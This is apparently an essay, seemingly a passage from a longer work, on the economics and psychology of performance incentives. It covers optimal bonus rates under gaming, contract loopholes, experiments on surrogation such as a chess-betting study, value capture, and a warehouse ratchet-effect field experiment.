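| Rate per ticket (b) | Real work | Splitting | Ticket count | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
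| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

The best rate is 0.2. Four fifths of the count then comes from splitting, and an auditor who discovered this would probably call the scheme a failure. But this technician does nothing without a bonus, so abolishing it would throw away a surplus that he and the manager could have shared. (If she can't lower his salary, she should pay only 0.1, because at 0.2 the bonuses cost her exactly what his work is worth.)

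Now suppose she treats the measure as the value and believes that every ticket is worth 1. She calculates the surplus as 5b − 2.5b², which is largest at b = 1, so she sets b = 1 and expects a surplus of 2.5. The actual surplus is −1.5. The technician gives his best response in both cases, so we can't infer from his rationality whether she has made a mistake.

The general rule uses two lists of weights. The list f gives the value of each activity, here (1, 0), and the list g gives its effect on the measure, here (1, 2). If we draw each list as an arrow, the best rate is

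b = (length of f ÷ length of g) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The ratio of lengths corrects for scale, so if every ticket counted ten times, the rate should be a tenth as large. The cosine corrects for misalignment. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case paying for the measure achieves nothing. Here the lengths are 1 and 2.24, the angle is 63 degrees and its cosine is 0.447, which gives 0.2 again. The square of the cosine is the share of the ideal surplus that the best rate can achieve. The ideal would be one unit of real work and no splitting, for a surplus of 0.5, and the manager gets a fifth of that.

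She might prefer to buy a better measure. Gibbons and Kaplan's *Formal Measures in Informal Management* describes a principal who can pay for a measure with a smaller angle. If new software made splitting add only 1 to the count, the best rate would be 0.5 and the surplus would be 0.25, a gain of 0.15. If the software costs more than that, she should keep the old count and accept the splitting.

Drawing on Baker's work, Gibbons warns that designers should choose a measure for the actions people take once it earns them money, though they may be tempted to choose one for its close correlation with what they want. Before there was a bonus, nobody at the help desk had a reason to split tickets. Busy shifts had higher ticket counts and produced more value than quiet ones, so count and value could have matched almost perfectly. A manager who relied on that record would have seen no sign that a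 bonus would cause trouble.

Risk lowers the best rate further. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) restates the full version of Baker's formula, in which the rate falls as the measure becomes noisier and as the agent dislikes risk more. When risk matters, even the ideal measure may be misaligned. In *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, Schnedler (2008) replies to Kerr that the best measure gives extra weight to tasks the agent finds easy. In a model like this one, the reason is that agents do more of an easy task for the same reward, so the principal can get useful effort while exposing them to less risk.

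### Weak incentives and fixed pay

In the ticket-splitting example the best incentive is weak but not zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks compete for effort, the best incentive can be none at all. Take their teacher, who teaches some curiosity and creative thinking unpaid, and suppose that test scores measure basic skills without any noise. The best bonus rate is then

value of tested skills − value of untested skills × C12/C22

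where the values are those of a little more effort on each, and C12/C22 is the amount of effort on untested skills that each extra unit on tested skills displaces. If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and the ratio is one half, the school should pay half of what the tested skills are worth to it. If untested skills are twice as valuable, it should pay nothing. If they are three times as valuable, the formula gives a negative rate, and the school should in theory dock teachers' pay for good results. Teachers could easily arrange bad results, however, so a sensible school would stop at zero.

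The house contractor is the extreme case. Suppose a job done with no courtesy or attention to detail is worth nothing to the owner. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor put all his time into being punctual, while a penalty for punctuality makes him neglect it completely and work fewer hours. The flat fee leaves him willing to divide his time as the owner asks, so it is best even if she can measure punctuality perfectly and he doesn't mind risk.

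Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why incentives inside companies tend to be weaker than those in markets. In the studies they cite, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee also owned the business, so he would lose money if he ran it down to increase this year's sales. An employed manager didn't bear that loss, so a strong sales bonus might have led him to neglect things that are hard to measure. The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the companies reasoned this way, because they may have dropped strong bonuses after bad experiences with them.

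A designer can do more than lower the rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. One teacher could then earn a bonus for basic skills while a colleague on a fixed salary taught the rest. An employer can also restrict what staff do besides their main work. So a manager who has chosen the best bonus for a badly designed job may still have made a mistake.

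### Loopholes that nobody has used yet

The designers in these models know everything the agent can do, but real designers often don't. California once required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", and riders strapped them to their arms. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke until someone noticed a typist eating lunch with one hand and repeatedly hitting the easiest key to reach with the other. In *Loopholes*, Jehiel and Newman (2009) ask why principals keep making such mistakes if they are rational and can learn from each other. They answer that when a contract prevents cheating, observers can't see that cheating was possible.

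In the model, each principal watches other people's agents when she is young and later offers a contract to an agent of her own. She doesn't know whether he will be able to cheat by putting effort into something that benefits him and earns her nothing. A loose contract is cheap but doesn't stop him from cheating. A tight one either pays him enough to prefer honest work or adds a clause that costs money to enforce.

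For example, suppose a successful project is worth 0.8 to the designer, and cheating is worth 0.6 to the agent per unit of effort. The best loose contract pays him 0.4 for success. It earns her 0.16 on average if he can't cheat, and nothing if he can. Paying him 0.6 earns her 0.12 either way, and we assume a clause would be more expensive. She should therefore offer the loose contract if she is more than 75 per cent sure that he can't cheat.

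Suppose that every principal starts out 70 per cent sure that cheating is impossible. On that belief alone, she would offer the tight contract. But each principal has first watched one agent, and if he was honest, she becomes more confident. All agents are honest if cheating is impossible, but only half are if it is possible, because half have tight contracts in the model's steady state. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 82 per cent, so she offers the loose contract. If cheating is in fact possible, her agent cheats. A young principal who sees this will offer a tight contract, and whoever watches the agent under that contract will see only honesty and offer a loose one.

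Nobody in this cycle reasons badly. Averaged over both possibilities, principals earn 0.13, which is more than the 0.12 they would earn if they all always offered the tight contract. In that case, which Jehiel and Newman call bureaucratic, they would never learn whether they needed the protection. Watching more agents also helps, because if each principal sees ten instead of one, the share of loose contracts when cheating is possible falls from a half to about a sixth.

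The cycle depends on principals seeing whether agents cheat but not seeing the contracts, and on their not learning from other principals' stories. Jehiel and Newman acknowledge that in the simplest version the mixture of contracts disappears if principals can read them. It returns if a tight contract could have some other purpose. For example, a rule against gathering in the coffee room might be there because of asbestos in the ceiling. The assumption that principals don't learn from stories is harder to accept for old tricks, because managers have been able to read about such tricks in Kerr's article since 1975. The model therefore excuses designers who miss a new loophole more than those who miss a well-known one.

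Experienced people sometimes miss new loopholes. In 2016 the clothing company J. Crew used a flaw in a complicated debt contract to move $250 million of collateral out of its lenders' reach. In *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, Badawi simulates how such flaws arise with a genetic algorithm. Each generation of contracts combines terms from earlier ones according to how well they performed. In the simulation, the parties gradually learn to allow the agent more freedom, and loopholes appear as a by-product.

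### Is the right reward enough?

Kerr wants organisations to reward the behaviour they hope for. Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, objects that many accounting researchers since Kerr have treated this as enough. They reduced the reward system to bonus plans, paid less attention to the other ways companies influence their staff, and assumed that people will do whatever the company measures and pays for. Drawing on research in economics and psychology, Manzoni adds that an intense effort to align incentives may be self-fulfilling and so do harm, presumably because treating staff as if only money motivates them may make that true.

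If he is right, a manager could work out Baker's formula correctly and still choose the wrong rate, because the formula treats the technician's other motives as fixed. In the multitask example's terms, the bonus might itself raise L, the share of the technician's motivation that comes from the score. Even a perfectly aligned bonus can fail if the technician misreads the rules.

Kerr accepts that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about their work without any formal reward. He says that the rewarder is then "only a fortunate bystander". That underrates the designer, who can choose whom to hire. A company board, for example, can pick a chief executive who cares about what it can't measure well. Chaigneau (2026) argues that this could explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments barely pay their chief executives for meeting them. Such a pay scheme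 could be good design, though Kerr might call it folly or hypocrisy.

How a company chooses its measures may also matter. Gibbons and Kaplan argue that staff who develop their own measures can do better than staff who are given apparently perfect ones from outside, because the work also leads them to agree on what the measures are for. They quote Brian Baker, who ran Mobil's American marketing and refining business and thought its measures would be useless to a competitor who hadn't put in the same hours of work. Baker was describing his own success, so this is weak evidence, but it is hard to see how a bonus formula alone could produce that agreement.

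### Telling an accepted cost from a blunder

Jehiel and Newman separate loopholes from cheating that a principal expects and tolerates because stopping it would cost too much. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the designer foresaw the gaming and set the incentive accordingly. Foresight alone isn't enough, because a manager who knows about ticket splitting and still pays 1 per ticket has made a worse mistake than one who has never heard of it.

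The design of a bonus scheme is better evidence of whether its designer expected gaming than the designer's later explanation, since anybody can claim afterwards to have expected it. Gibbs and colleagues surveyed managers in car dealerships about their bonuses and the measures used to set them. The dealerships seemed to base the main bonus on the best measure available, judged by risk, distortion and how easily staff could manipulate it. Some added smaller bonuses based on other measures or a supervisor's discretion, which seemed to reduce the temptation to manipulate the main measure. Designers who expected gaming would set bonuses this way, but the dealerships could also have copied schemes that had worked elsewhere.

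Gibbs and colleagues also distinguish manipulation that the firm can predict from manipulation that depends on what an employee learns after the scheme starts. The firm can allow for the predictable kind when it sets the rate. For the other kind, it can tie less pay to the measure overall and let a supervisor adjust the bonus after seeing what happened.

The designer's reaction to discovering manipulation can also suggest whether it had already accepted the problem. The food company H.J. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, and they manipulated the timing of shipments to keep earnings rising steadily. When this came out, Heinz brought in costly accounting and supervisory procedures and changed its reporting lines. It would have had little reason to do so if it had already accepted the manipulation as a drawback of the bonus. Heinz could probably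 have foreseen the problem, since a bonus that depends on reaching a threshold gives managers an obvious reason to manipulate earnings to reach it.

When the designer didn't foresee the gaming, we can ask how much it would have cost to prevent. In Jehiel and Newman's model, a principal omits a protection only if she is sure enough that nobody can cheat, and the cheaper the protection, the surer she must be. She would leave out a clause that cost almost nothing only if she were almost certain. California could have written "on the head" into its helmet law from the start, although the police would still have had to enforce it.

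A designer may also accept gaming because somebody else bears the cost. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics persuaded customers to authorise repairs they didn't need. Sears dropped the plan in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair business there. Until then the unnecessary repairs may well have been profitable. The surplus in the ticket-splitting example covers only the principal and the agent, so a scheme can be best for both of them and still cheat the customers.

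The managers of Kerr's insurance company may or may not have made a mistake. If they had found that checking doubtful claims would cost more than overpaying, paying when in doubt was sensible. If they believed that few complaints meant accurate payments, they made the same mistake as the manager who pays 1 per ticket. Kerr doesn't report how much the company overpaid or what checking would have cost.

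## Do people come to mistake the measure for the goal?

If the managers of Kerr's insurance company believed that few complaints meant accurate payments, they had mistaken a measure for its goal. Accounting researchers have run experiments on how easily people do this and whether pay makes it worse. In some experiments, people kept favouring a measure when doing so no longer increased their pay, which the models of rational gaming don't predict.

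The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri wrote in 1975 that things that convey information about something else are called surrogates. A thermometer reading is a surrogate, and there is nothing wrong with using one. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) defines surrogation as a mistake in which managers don't fully appreciate that a measure only represents what the firm is after, and act as though it were the thing itself. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers might survey them. A manager who surrogates treats the survey score as satisfaction, and makes bad decisions wherever the two differ.

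This definition covers both what the manager thinks and what he does. Someone who chases the survey score purely for a bonus meets the second part but not the first. Researchers can easily miss the difference because they mostly observe behaviour. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, illustrates surrogation with professors who know that student ratings will affect their evaluations and give higher grades towards the end of the semester to improve those ratings. But these professors seem to understand very well what the ratings are and how to get them, and on the facts given they are making a best response. To show surrogation, an experimenter has to remove the reason for gaming and see whether the behaviour continues.

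### Paying for one measure or several

Choi and colleagues explain surrogation by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. This happens when the quality they were asked about is hard to judge, a related one comes easily to mind, and they don't consciously reject the substitution. For example, people asked whether customers are satisfied may answer with last month's score because that is easier.

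If surrogation works this way, it should depend on how many measures determine pay. A manager whose bonus depends only on the survey score will probably think of that score whenever he thinks of satisfaction. If his bonus also depends on repeat purchases, and one measure rises while the other falls, he has to ask himself what satisfaction is before he can say whether it has improved. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that people surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal than when it depended on only one.

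A clear-headed manager who cared only about money might show the same pattern, because he would gain less by raising one measure at the expense of everything else if his bonus depended on several. So the comparison between one measure and several doesn't establish that anyone was confused. The better evidence for confusion is that the tendency persisted without the incentive, and also when the incentives changed so that people who maximised the measure gave up something worth more to them. A person who only wanted the money would have stopped in both cases.

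Akinyele's own experiment is harder to interpret. He recruited 80 people online to play managers, who read a short case and made some decisions. Those whose pay depended on performance surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. But participants could earn up to $9, depending on their decisions and pay scheme, so some of the difference may have come from people trying to earn more.

Akinyele also proposes a different mechanism, inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. A driver waiting to turn right may watch the red light so closely that he misses a pedestrian. Similarly, a manager would never look at the other evidence about satisfaction, but he wouldn't replace satisfaction with the survey score in his mind. Akinyele takes his result as support for this account, but it fits attribute substitution equally well.

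### The chess experiment

Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, separated, in the same people, gaming for a reward from gaming that continues after the reward ends. He used chess because there are two ways to judge who is winning an unfinished game. The material count compares the value of the pieces each side has left, usually with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. The engine score, which a chess computer calculates, also considers where the pieces stand, such as whether one player controls the board or has a better defence. The engine score better predicts who will win, but anyone can work out the material count in a few seconds.

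Experienced players took the role of employees. In each of three phases they studied ten positions, with the material count for each, and bet on whether white or black would win. They also wrote a few sentences explaining each bet.

In the first phase, the players bet for themselves. In the second, they bet on behalf of a boss, who judged four employees at a time and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw the bets and the material counts but not the boards, the engine scores or the results. In the third phase, they bet for themselves again.

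Strategic Finance describes two of the positions, which the engine scored almost equally, at 4.34 and 4.36. In the first, the material count was 4, so the player who was ahead owed almost all of the advantage to having more pieces. In the second, the material count was 0, meaning the two sides had equal material, and one was winning because its pieces were much better placed. A player who judged both positions correctly would have had no reason to bet much more on the first.

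Bentley measured each player's bias towards material in the following way:

bias = average bet on positions won by material − average bet on positions won by placement

Suppose that a player bets an average of 60 on the first kind and 50 on the second when he plays for himself. (These figures are invented.) The difference, 10, is his bias. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because even a good player may be less sure of an advantage in placement than a computer is, and it makes sense to bet less when one is less sure. Bentley looks at how the bias changes. If the player bets 70 and 40 for the boss, his bias rises to 30, and Bentley calls the extra 20 operational distortion. If he then bets 65 and 45 for himself, his bias falls to 20, still 10 above its starting level. Bentley counts a bias that stays above its starting level as surrogation.

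Players whose boss could not read their explanations became more biased when the boss judged them, and their bias didn't return to its earlier level when they went back to betting for themselves.

The rise in the second phase was sensible. A boss who saw a large bet on a game with level material could not tell insight from recklessness, and three other employees were competing for the same bonus, so players had reason to make bets that would look good next to the material count, whatever they thought of the position. In the third phase, nobody was judging the players and they kept their own winnings, so a player who wanted to win as much as possible should have gone back to his old way of betting. The remaining bias was therefore a mistake by his own standard, unless he had some other aim.

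Bentley let a second group of players show their explanations to the boss. These players bet for the boss much as they had bet for themselves, and they showed no surrogation afterwards. Both groups went through the same three phases and wrote the same amount, so tiredness or practice can't explain why the first group's bias lasted.

Players who could explain their bets earned as much for their boss as they had earned for themselves. This is a little surprising, because the boss couldn't see the board and so couldn't check the explanations. A player who cared only about the bonus could have bet on material and written something impressive, or bet carelessly and invented a reason. These players were apparently willing to make good bets as long as they could explain them, which suggests that the players in the first group distorted their bets because they expected honest ones to look bad.

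Strategic Finance concludes that this kind of bias is very hard to remove once a company has introduced the incentives. The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because it showed only that the bias lasted through ten more positions. A player who had lost money on such bets for a month might well have corrected it.

### Why did the bias last?

Bentley thinks the players came to believe that material reflected the state of the game better than it does, perhaps to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting one way and believing another. Someone who has just made a series of bets on material, and who likes to think of himself as an honest judge of chess, can remove the conflict by deciding that material is what counts. In support of this interpretation, the chance to explain bets to the boss made more difference to players with a strong preference for consistency, who would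 have found such a conflict most unpleasant.

Habit could also have kept the bias going. The players had just practised looking at the material count first and betting accordingly, and they may have carried on without believing anything new. The success of the explanations doesn't count against this, because the second group never bet in a distorted way and had no bad habit to continue. What the players wrote in the third phase is more informative, because those who had explained themselves to the boss were more likely to mention aspects of the game that no count can measure. The two groups therefore seem to have differed in what they thought about as well as how much they bet, although what people pay attention to can also be a habit.

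Or the players might have made a reasonable inference. Someone chose the material count to report to the boss, and people usually choose measures for a reason. Suppose a new help desk technician thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the ticket count is a good guide to service. He believes that a manager would adopt the count 80 per cent of the time if it were a good guide and, because tickets are easy to count, 40 per cent of the time if it weren't. When he learns that his manager has adopted it, his confidence that it is a good guide should rise, by Bayes' rule, to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. He may be wrong, but his reasoning is sound given what he knew. If he thought that managers adopt whatever is easy to count, whether or not it is a good guide, his manager's choice would give him no reason to change his mind.

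This explanation fits a new employee better than an experienced chess player. Bentley's players had presumably known for years what material is worth, so they would have learned almost nothing about chess from an experimenter's choice of measure. The boss also saw the material count in both groups, yet only one group became more biased. However, the other group knew that their boss would also read about features of the game besides material, and could have taken that as a sign that those features mattered.

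An experimenter could distinguish between these three interpretations by changing the second phase. The table shows what each predicts for a player who afterwards bets for himself.

| Why the bias lasts | If he only watches a boss judge other players | If a coin toss in front of him picks the measure | If the experimenter orders him to favour material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | No bias, as he has practised nothing | Bias | Bias |
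| Wish for consistency | No bias, as he has nothing to justify | Bias | Little bias, as the choice wasn't his |
| Inference from the measure | Bias | No bias | Bias, if he takes the order as advice |

It would also help to ask players, before they bet, to estimate the chance that white will win, and to pay them for accuracy. A player who gives the right odds and then bets too much on material doesn't have a false belief about chess.

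The seriousness of the failure depends on which explanation is correct. Adopting a belief because it makes one's past conduct look better is a failure of reasoning on almost any account. Carrying on from habit is a less serious mistake, which most people make because they can't rethink everything they do. An agent who draws a sensible inference from a badly chosen measure is hardly at fault.

### Surrogation without a reward

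The players in Bentley's first group surrogated after distorting their bets for a bonus. Other experimenters have removed the bonus. *Surrogation*, a research talk about measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure makes managers surrogate, even when it doesn't affect their pay. Money can't explain this, and neither can a wish to justify earlier gaming, because nobody had a reason to game. Inference could still explain it, since employees may suppose that a company measures what it cares about.

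The talk also reports support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort. That fits attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a harder one. It also makes surrogating harder to call irrational. If two suppliers are almost equally good, a manager who simply picks the one with the better rating is probably using his time sensibly. Saving effort is a poor excuse when the decision is important and the other evidence is in front of him.

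*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* examines the same question with a brain-imaging experiment. Concrete words activate some brain regions more than abstract words do, and others less. In the experiment, phrases naming measures showed the same pattern when compared with phrases naming strategies. Participants who had more brain activity and took longer to respond were less prone to mistake the measure for the strategy.

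The first finding helps explain why measures come to mind so easily. But "survey score" is a more concrete phrase than "customer satisfaction", so someone who never confused the two could still process them differently. The second finding is a correlation. The researchers say it affirms the idea that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. That may be true, but people who already understood the difference between measure and strategy might also have taken longer because they had more to think about. An experimenter could find out by making some people answer quickly and others wait. Brain activity also can't show whether a person who follows the measure believes it is the goal or has not bothered to ask.

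### What makes people remember the goal

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the three researchers who named surrogation, tested whether discussing a strategy makes managers surrogate less, as it should if they surrogate because they have never thought properly about it. Managers who took part in choosing the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, the researchers did not find that discussing the strategy without choosing it made any difference.

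One study concludes that taking part in choosing a strategy is both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal. "Necessary" is too strong, because surrogation also fell when people had no say in the strategy but were paid on several measures or allowed to explain themselves. Still, a lack of information doesn't easily explain the result. Deliberating about the strategy should tell people what it is for, but deliberation alone wasn't enough to reduce surrogation. Perhaps people who choose a goal want it more, and so have a motive to check whether the measure still serves it. If so, surrogation depends on what people care about as well as what they believe.

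Giving managers control over the measures also seems to reduce surrogation. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports an experiment about investments in new products, in which some managers had a flexible measurement system. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, this means that managers may modify the measures to suit new needs as they carry out their strategy. Flexibility significantly lowered surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when the investment decisions had opportunity costs. A manager who has to decide whether a measure still works can't easily forget that it stands for something else, but managers in a stable business may seldom have to make that decision.

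Managers in real companies don't always lose sight of the goal. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies from the medical devices industry, in which managers had to reconcile competing measures of cost, quality and service and did so with the underlying goals in mind. This is consistent with the finding that several measures are safer than one, though two case studies can't show that the number of measures was the reason.

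The article gives much of the credit to company values, rituals and stories. Akinyele, by contrast, found that people in a controlling organisation did not surrogate more than people in a flexible one, although he had expected them to. But his participants only read about the organisation in a short case, which is a weak substitute for working in one, and with about 20 people for each combination of culture and pay, he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

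### When the aim changes instead

All of this research treats the person who follows the measure as someone who still wants the original goal. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a person adopts a simplified value from outside and it takes over, so that they no longer want the original goal. He describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals.

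John and Shelley needn't have held any false belief. If asked, they would presumably have said that 10,000 steps were not the same thing as friendship. They would have surrogated if they had believed that steps were the same thing as health. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friends. The device gave them a clear step count every day, but they had no such number for the opera.

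Nguyen thinks people can use a measure without being captured by it. A person may aim at step counts for a few months because "feeling at home in my body" is too vague to act on each morning, and then ask whether she feels any better. If she doesn't, she drops the step count or adds something to it. Someone who wants to work for immigration reform may consult the law school rankings because a well-known school would give her influence, and still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism. Both people are still guided by their own values. In value capture, a person adopts an outside measure without adapting it, and it becomes her main source of reasons in that part of her life. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten about that goal.

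John and Shelley got their steps, so they behaved rationally given their current aim. They may have done badly by the aim they started with, but people often change their aims without being irrational. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend, and what he now values in it differs from what she first showed him.

Nguyen objects to value capture because it stops people from developing their values through experience. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how life goes under them. Interest and enjoyment suggest that a goal suits them, while boredom and dread suggest that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home from his trips happy.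 Other climbers flourish on the difficulty scale, but a climber captured by it would have kept pursuing it whether or not it suited him.

The best argument for calling value capture a failure of reasoning rests on the idea that experience is evidence about which goals suit us. On that view, a captured person ignores evidence, much as a surrogating manager ignores signs that customers are unhappy. The failure would be procedural in Simon's sense, because it lies in how the person adopted and kept the goal. Anyone who thinks goals can't be right or wrong will reject this argument, but Nguyen also offers a version that needs no theory of the good life. People who adjust their goals in response to interest and boredom are more likely to end up with lives that interest them, so anyone who wants such a life has a reason to keep adjusting.

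A further difficulty is that many people choose value capture. They buy a Fitbit or use the language app Duolingo because they know that earning points will motivate them to do things they would otherwise put off. Nguyen accepts that this can be worthwhile. He compares value capture to outsourcing, which saves effort but gives a worse fit. He once tried to argue that value capture violates autonomy, but found that the argument failed in light of philosophical work on how much everyone's autonomy depends on other people.

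Choosing capture may be rational for someone who is sure to go on wanting what the measure tracks. Anyone else takes a risk, because once the measure has become his goal, he may not check whether it still serves him. A sensible buyer would arrange checks in advance, for example by lending the device to a friend for a week every few months. Nguyen wouldn't call this capture, because the buyer would be using the measure as a tool.

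Some cases are hard to classify as a change of belief or a change of aim. In application capture, the academic says that she cares about truth but judges her papers by their citations. She might know that the two differ, and would say so in a seminar, yet never use this knowledge when she looks at her own work. By her own stated values, she is making a mistake. She also comes close to the definition of surrogation, since she doesn't fully appreciate that citations only represent what she wants and treats them as the thing itself.

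Nguyen's main example, the law school applicants who seem to care about the rankings directly, can also be read both ways. His evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied applicants' online discussions. Before the magazine US News and World Report began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted, because some schools served local communities while others prepared students for corporate law. Afterwards, the rankings dominated most applicants' choices. But an applicant who believed that the top-ranked school would give her the best education would write much the same things online as one who cared only about the rank. The first applicant's mistake would be about the schools, and it might be a reasonable one, since she has never attended a law school and the rankings look like expert advice.

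One could tell such applicants that the ranking depends mostly on entering students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment rate. This would give them a reason to reconsider lower-ranked schools if they wanted a good education, but not if they wanted the rank itself.

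## Do people who reason better game more or less?

Comparing people of different reasoning ability is another way to tell an error from a best response, since better reasoners should make fewer errors and spot more ways to gain. The most thorough comparison is Abeler and colleagues' study of the warehouse workers, mentioned earlier, who overlooked part of their pay scheme. Most of the details below come from their 2023 working paper. The version published in the American Economic Review in December 2025 uses "opacity" instead of "shrouding" for the same idea.

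### A warehouse where it paid to work slowly

The workers collected products for online orders, scanning each item before they put it in a delivery container. At first the firm paid them only by the hour. It then added a weekly bonus for speed, and the workers responded to the extra money by raising output about 12.5 per cent relative to another of the firm's warehouses, where the pay scheme hadn't changed.

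The bonus depended on a worker's scans divided by a target. The target varied across the warehouse because some products are harder to handle. Fixed targets go out of date as machinery and stock change, so the firm wanted to reset them using the workers' own recent speed. Fast work now would then raise the target later, which economists call a ratchet effect.

Suppose that the target and the warehouse average are both 100 scans an hour, and that a worker's next target will be halfway between the average and his own speed. If he scans 120 an hour now, he scores 1.2, but his next target rises to 110 and the same speed then scores only 1.09. If he scans 100 now, he scores 1.0, keeps his target of 100, and can score 1.2 later by speeding up to 120. Hurrying now raises his current score by 0.2 but lowers his later score by 0.11, so he gains only 0.09 overall. A worker who understands this should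 slow down, which is a form of gaming because it raises his later score without shipping any more orders.

The firm agreed to try the scheme on 1,294 new hires, whom Abeler and colleagues divided at random. In their fourth to sixth weeks, all had the same targets and bonus. But 631 knew that their speed in those weeks would help set their own targets for the next three weeks, while the other 663 knew that theirs would not. Output in the first group was 0.1 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 per cent to a rise of 1.0 per cent).

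To work out what rational workers would have done, Abeler and colleagues built a model of a worker who weighs his bonus against the effort it takes, and who may also enjoy the work or fear dismissal. They fitted it to the way similar workers had responded to the original bonus. The data couldn't settle how much of the workers' motivation had nothing to do with the bonus, so the model gives a range of predictions, from a cut in effort of 5.5 per cent to one of 90 per cent. (In the appendix to the published version, Abeler and colleagues give the minimum as 5 per cent.)

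The high predictions arise because the firm paid no bonus below a certain score, so a worker who had slowed enough to lose the bonus might as well slow a lot more. Few people are likely to work at a tenth of their usual pace in front of their colleagues, so the low end of the predicted range is the fairer comparison, and even that is more than fifty times the observed fall.

In a second trial, 1,447 workers had ten months to learn. Everyone's targets each month equalled the average speed of a randomly chosen group in the month before, so members of that group had a reason to slow down that their colleagues lacked. They worked 1.0 per cent more slowly than the others, and the gap grew slightly, but not significantly, over the ten months. This result is harder to interpret, because one person has little influence on the average of a large group and may sensibly ignore it. But even where only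 about five people effectively determined a target, speed fell by only about 2 per cent.

Fear of dismissal is an unlikely explanation. The firm's policy was to give extra training to workers who stayed more than 30 per cent below average speed, and it dismissed only about 0.2 per cent of its workers a month, mostly over attendance. Concern about next month's target is also an unlikely explanation, because patient workers, who had the most reason to care about it, did not slow down more than impatient ones.

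### Making the ratchet easier to see

Abeler and colleagues then invited the warehouse staff to take part in an online experiment, and 430 did. They earned money by clicking a button as often as they could in 90 seconds, over several periods. Some worked under a complex scheme like the one in the warehouse, in which the target for the second period was the average of their clicks in the first and a random number close to 300. Others had a simple scheme with a fixed target, but the experimenters subtracted their first-period earnings from their second-period earnings. Under both schemes, participants could earn more overall by clicking slowly in the first period.

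| | Complex scheme | Simple scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average clicks when it paid to go slowly | 440 | 337 |
| Clicks predicted for a rational worker | 397 at most | 347 |
| Workers who mentioned a reason to go slowly | 19 per cent | 44 per cent |

The last row comes from asking workers how someone could earn the most money in total. Under the complex scheme, the most common answer was some version of "Click fast!"

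Under the simple scheme, the average was close to the rational prediction, but individual workers may not have been. If the 56 per cent who didn't mention the ratchet had carried on at 440 clicks, the rest would have had to average about 206, far below that prediction. More likely, some workers slowed down but couldn't explain why, or didn't bother to.

The workers also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Under the complex scheme, workers who got at most one question right hardly responded to the ratchet, while those who got two or three right slowed down. Workers with higher scores also responded more strongly under the simple scheme and were more likely to mention the ratchet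 under both schemes.

Two other measures of reasoning, including a test of the ability to work backwards from the end of a game, did not consistently predict the response. When researchers try several measures and one succeeds, that result may be luck. Abeler and colleagues acknowledge this, and they repeated the experiment with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The reflection test again predicted the response. These workers also scored higher on the test and slowed down more than the warehouse staff.

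Further experiments found that three features of the complex scheme made the ratchet hard to see, and each moved people further from the rational response. The scheme described the consequences in terms of targets rather than money, made early work lower the later rate of pay instead of deducting a sum, and included the distracting random number. Even a fairly good grasp of the scheme may not be enough for people to respond rationally. In Abeler and colleagues' model, a Mechanical Turk worker who takes 85 per cent of the later loss into account still clicks 425 times, whereas someone who fully understood the scheme would not click at all.

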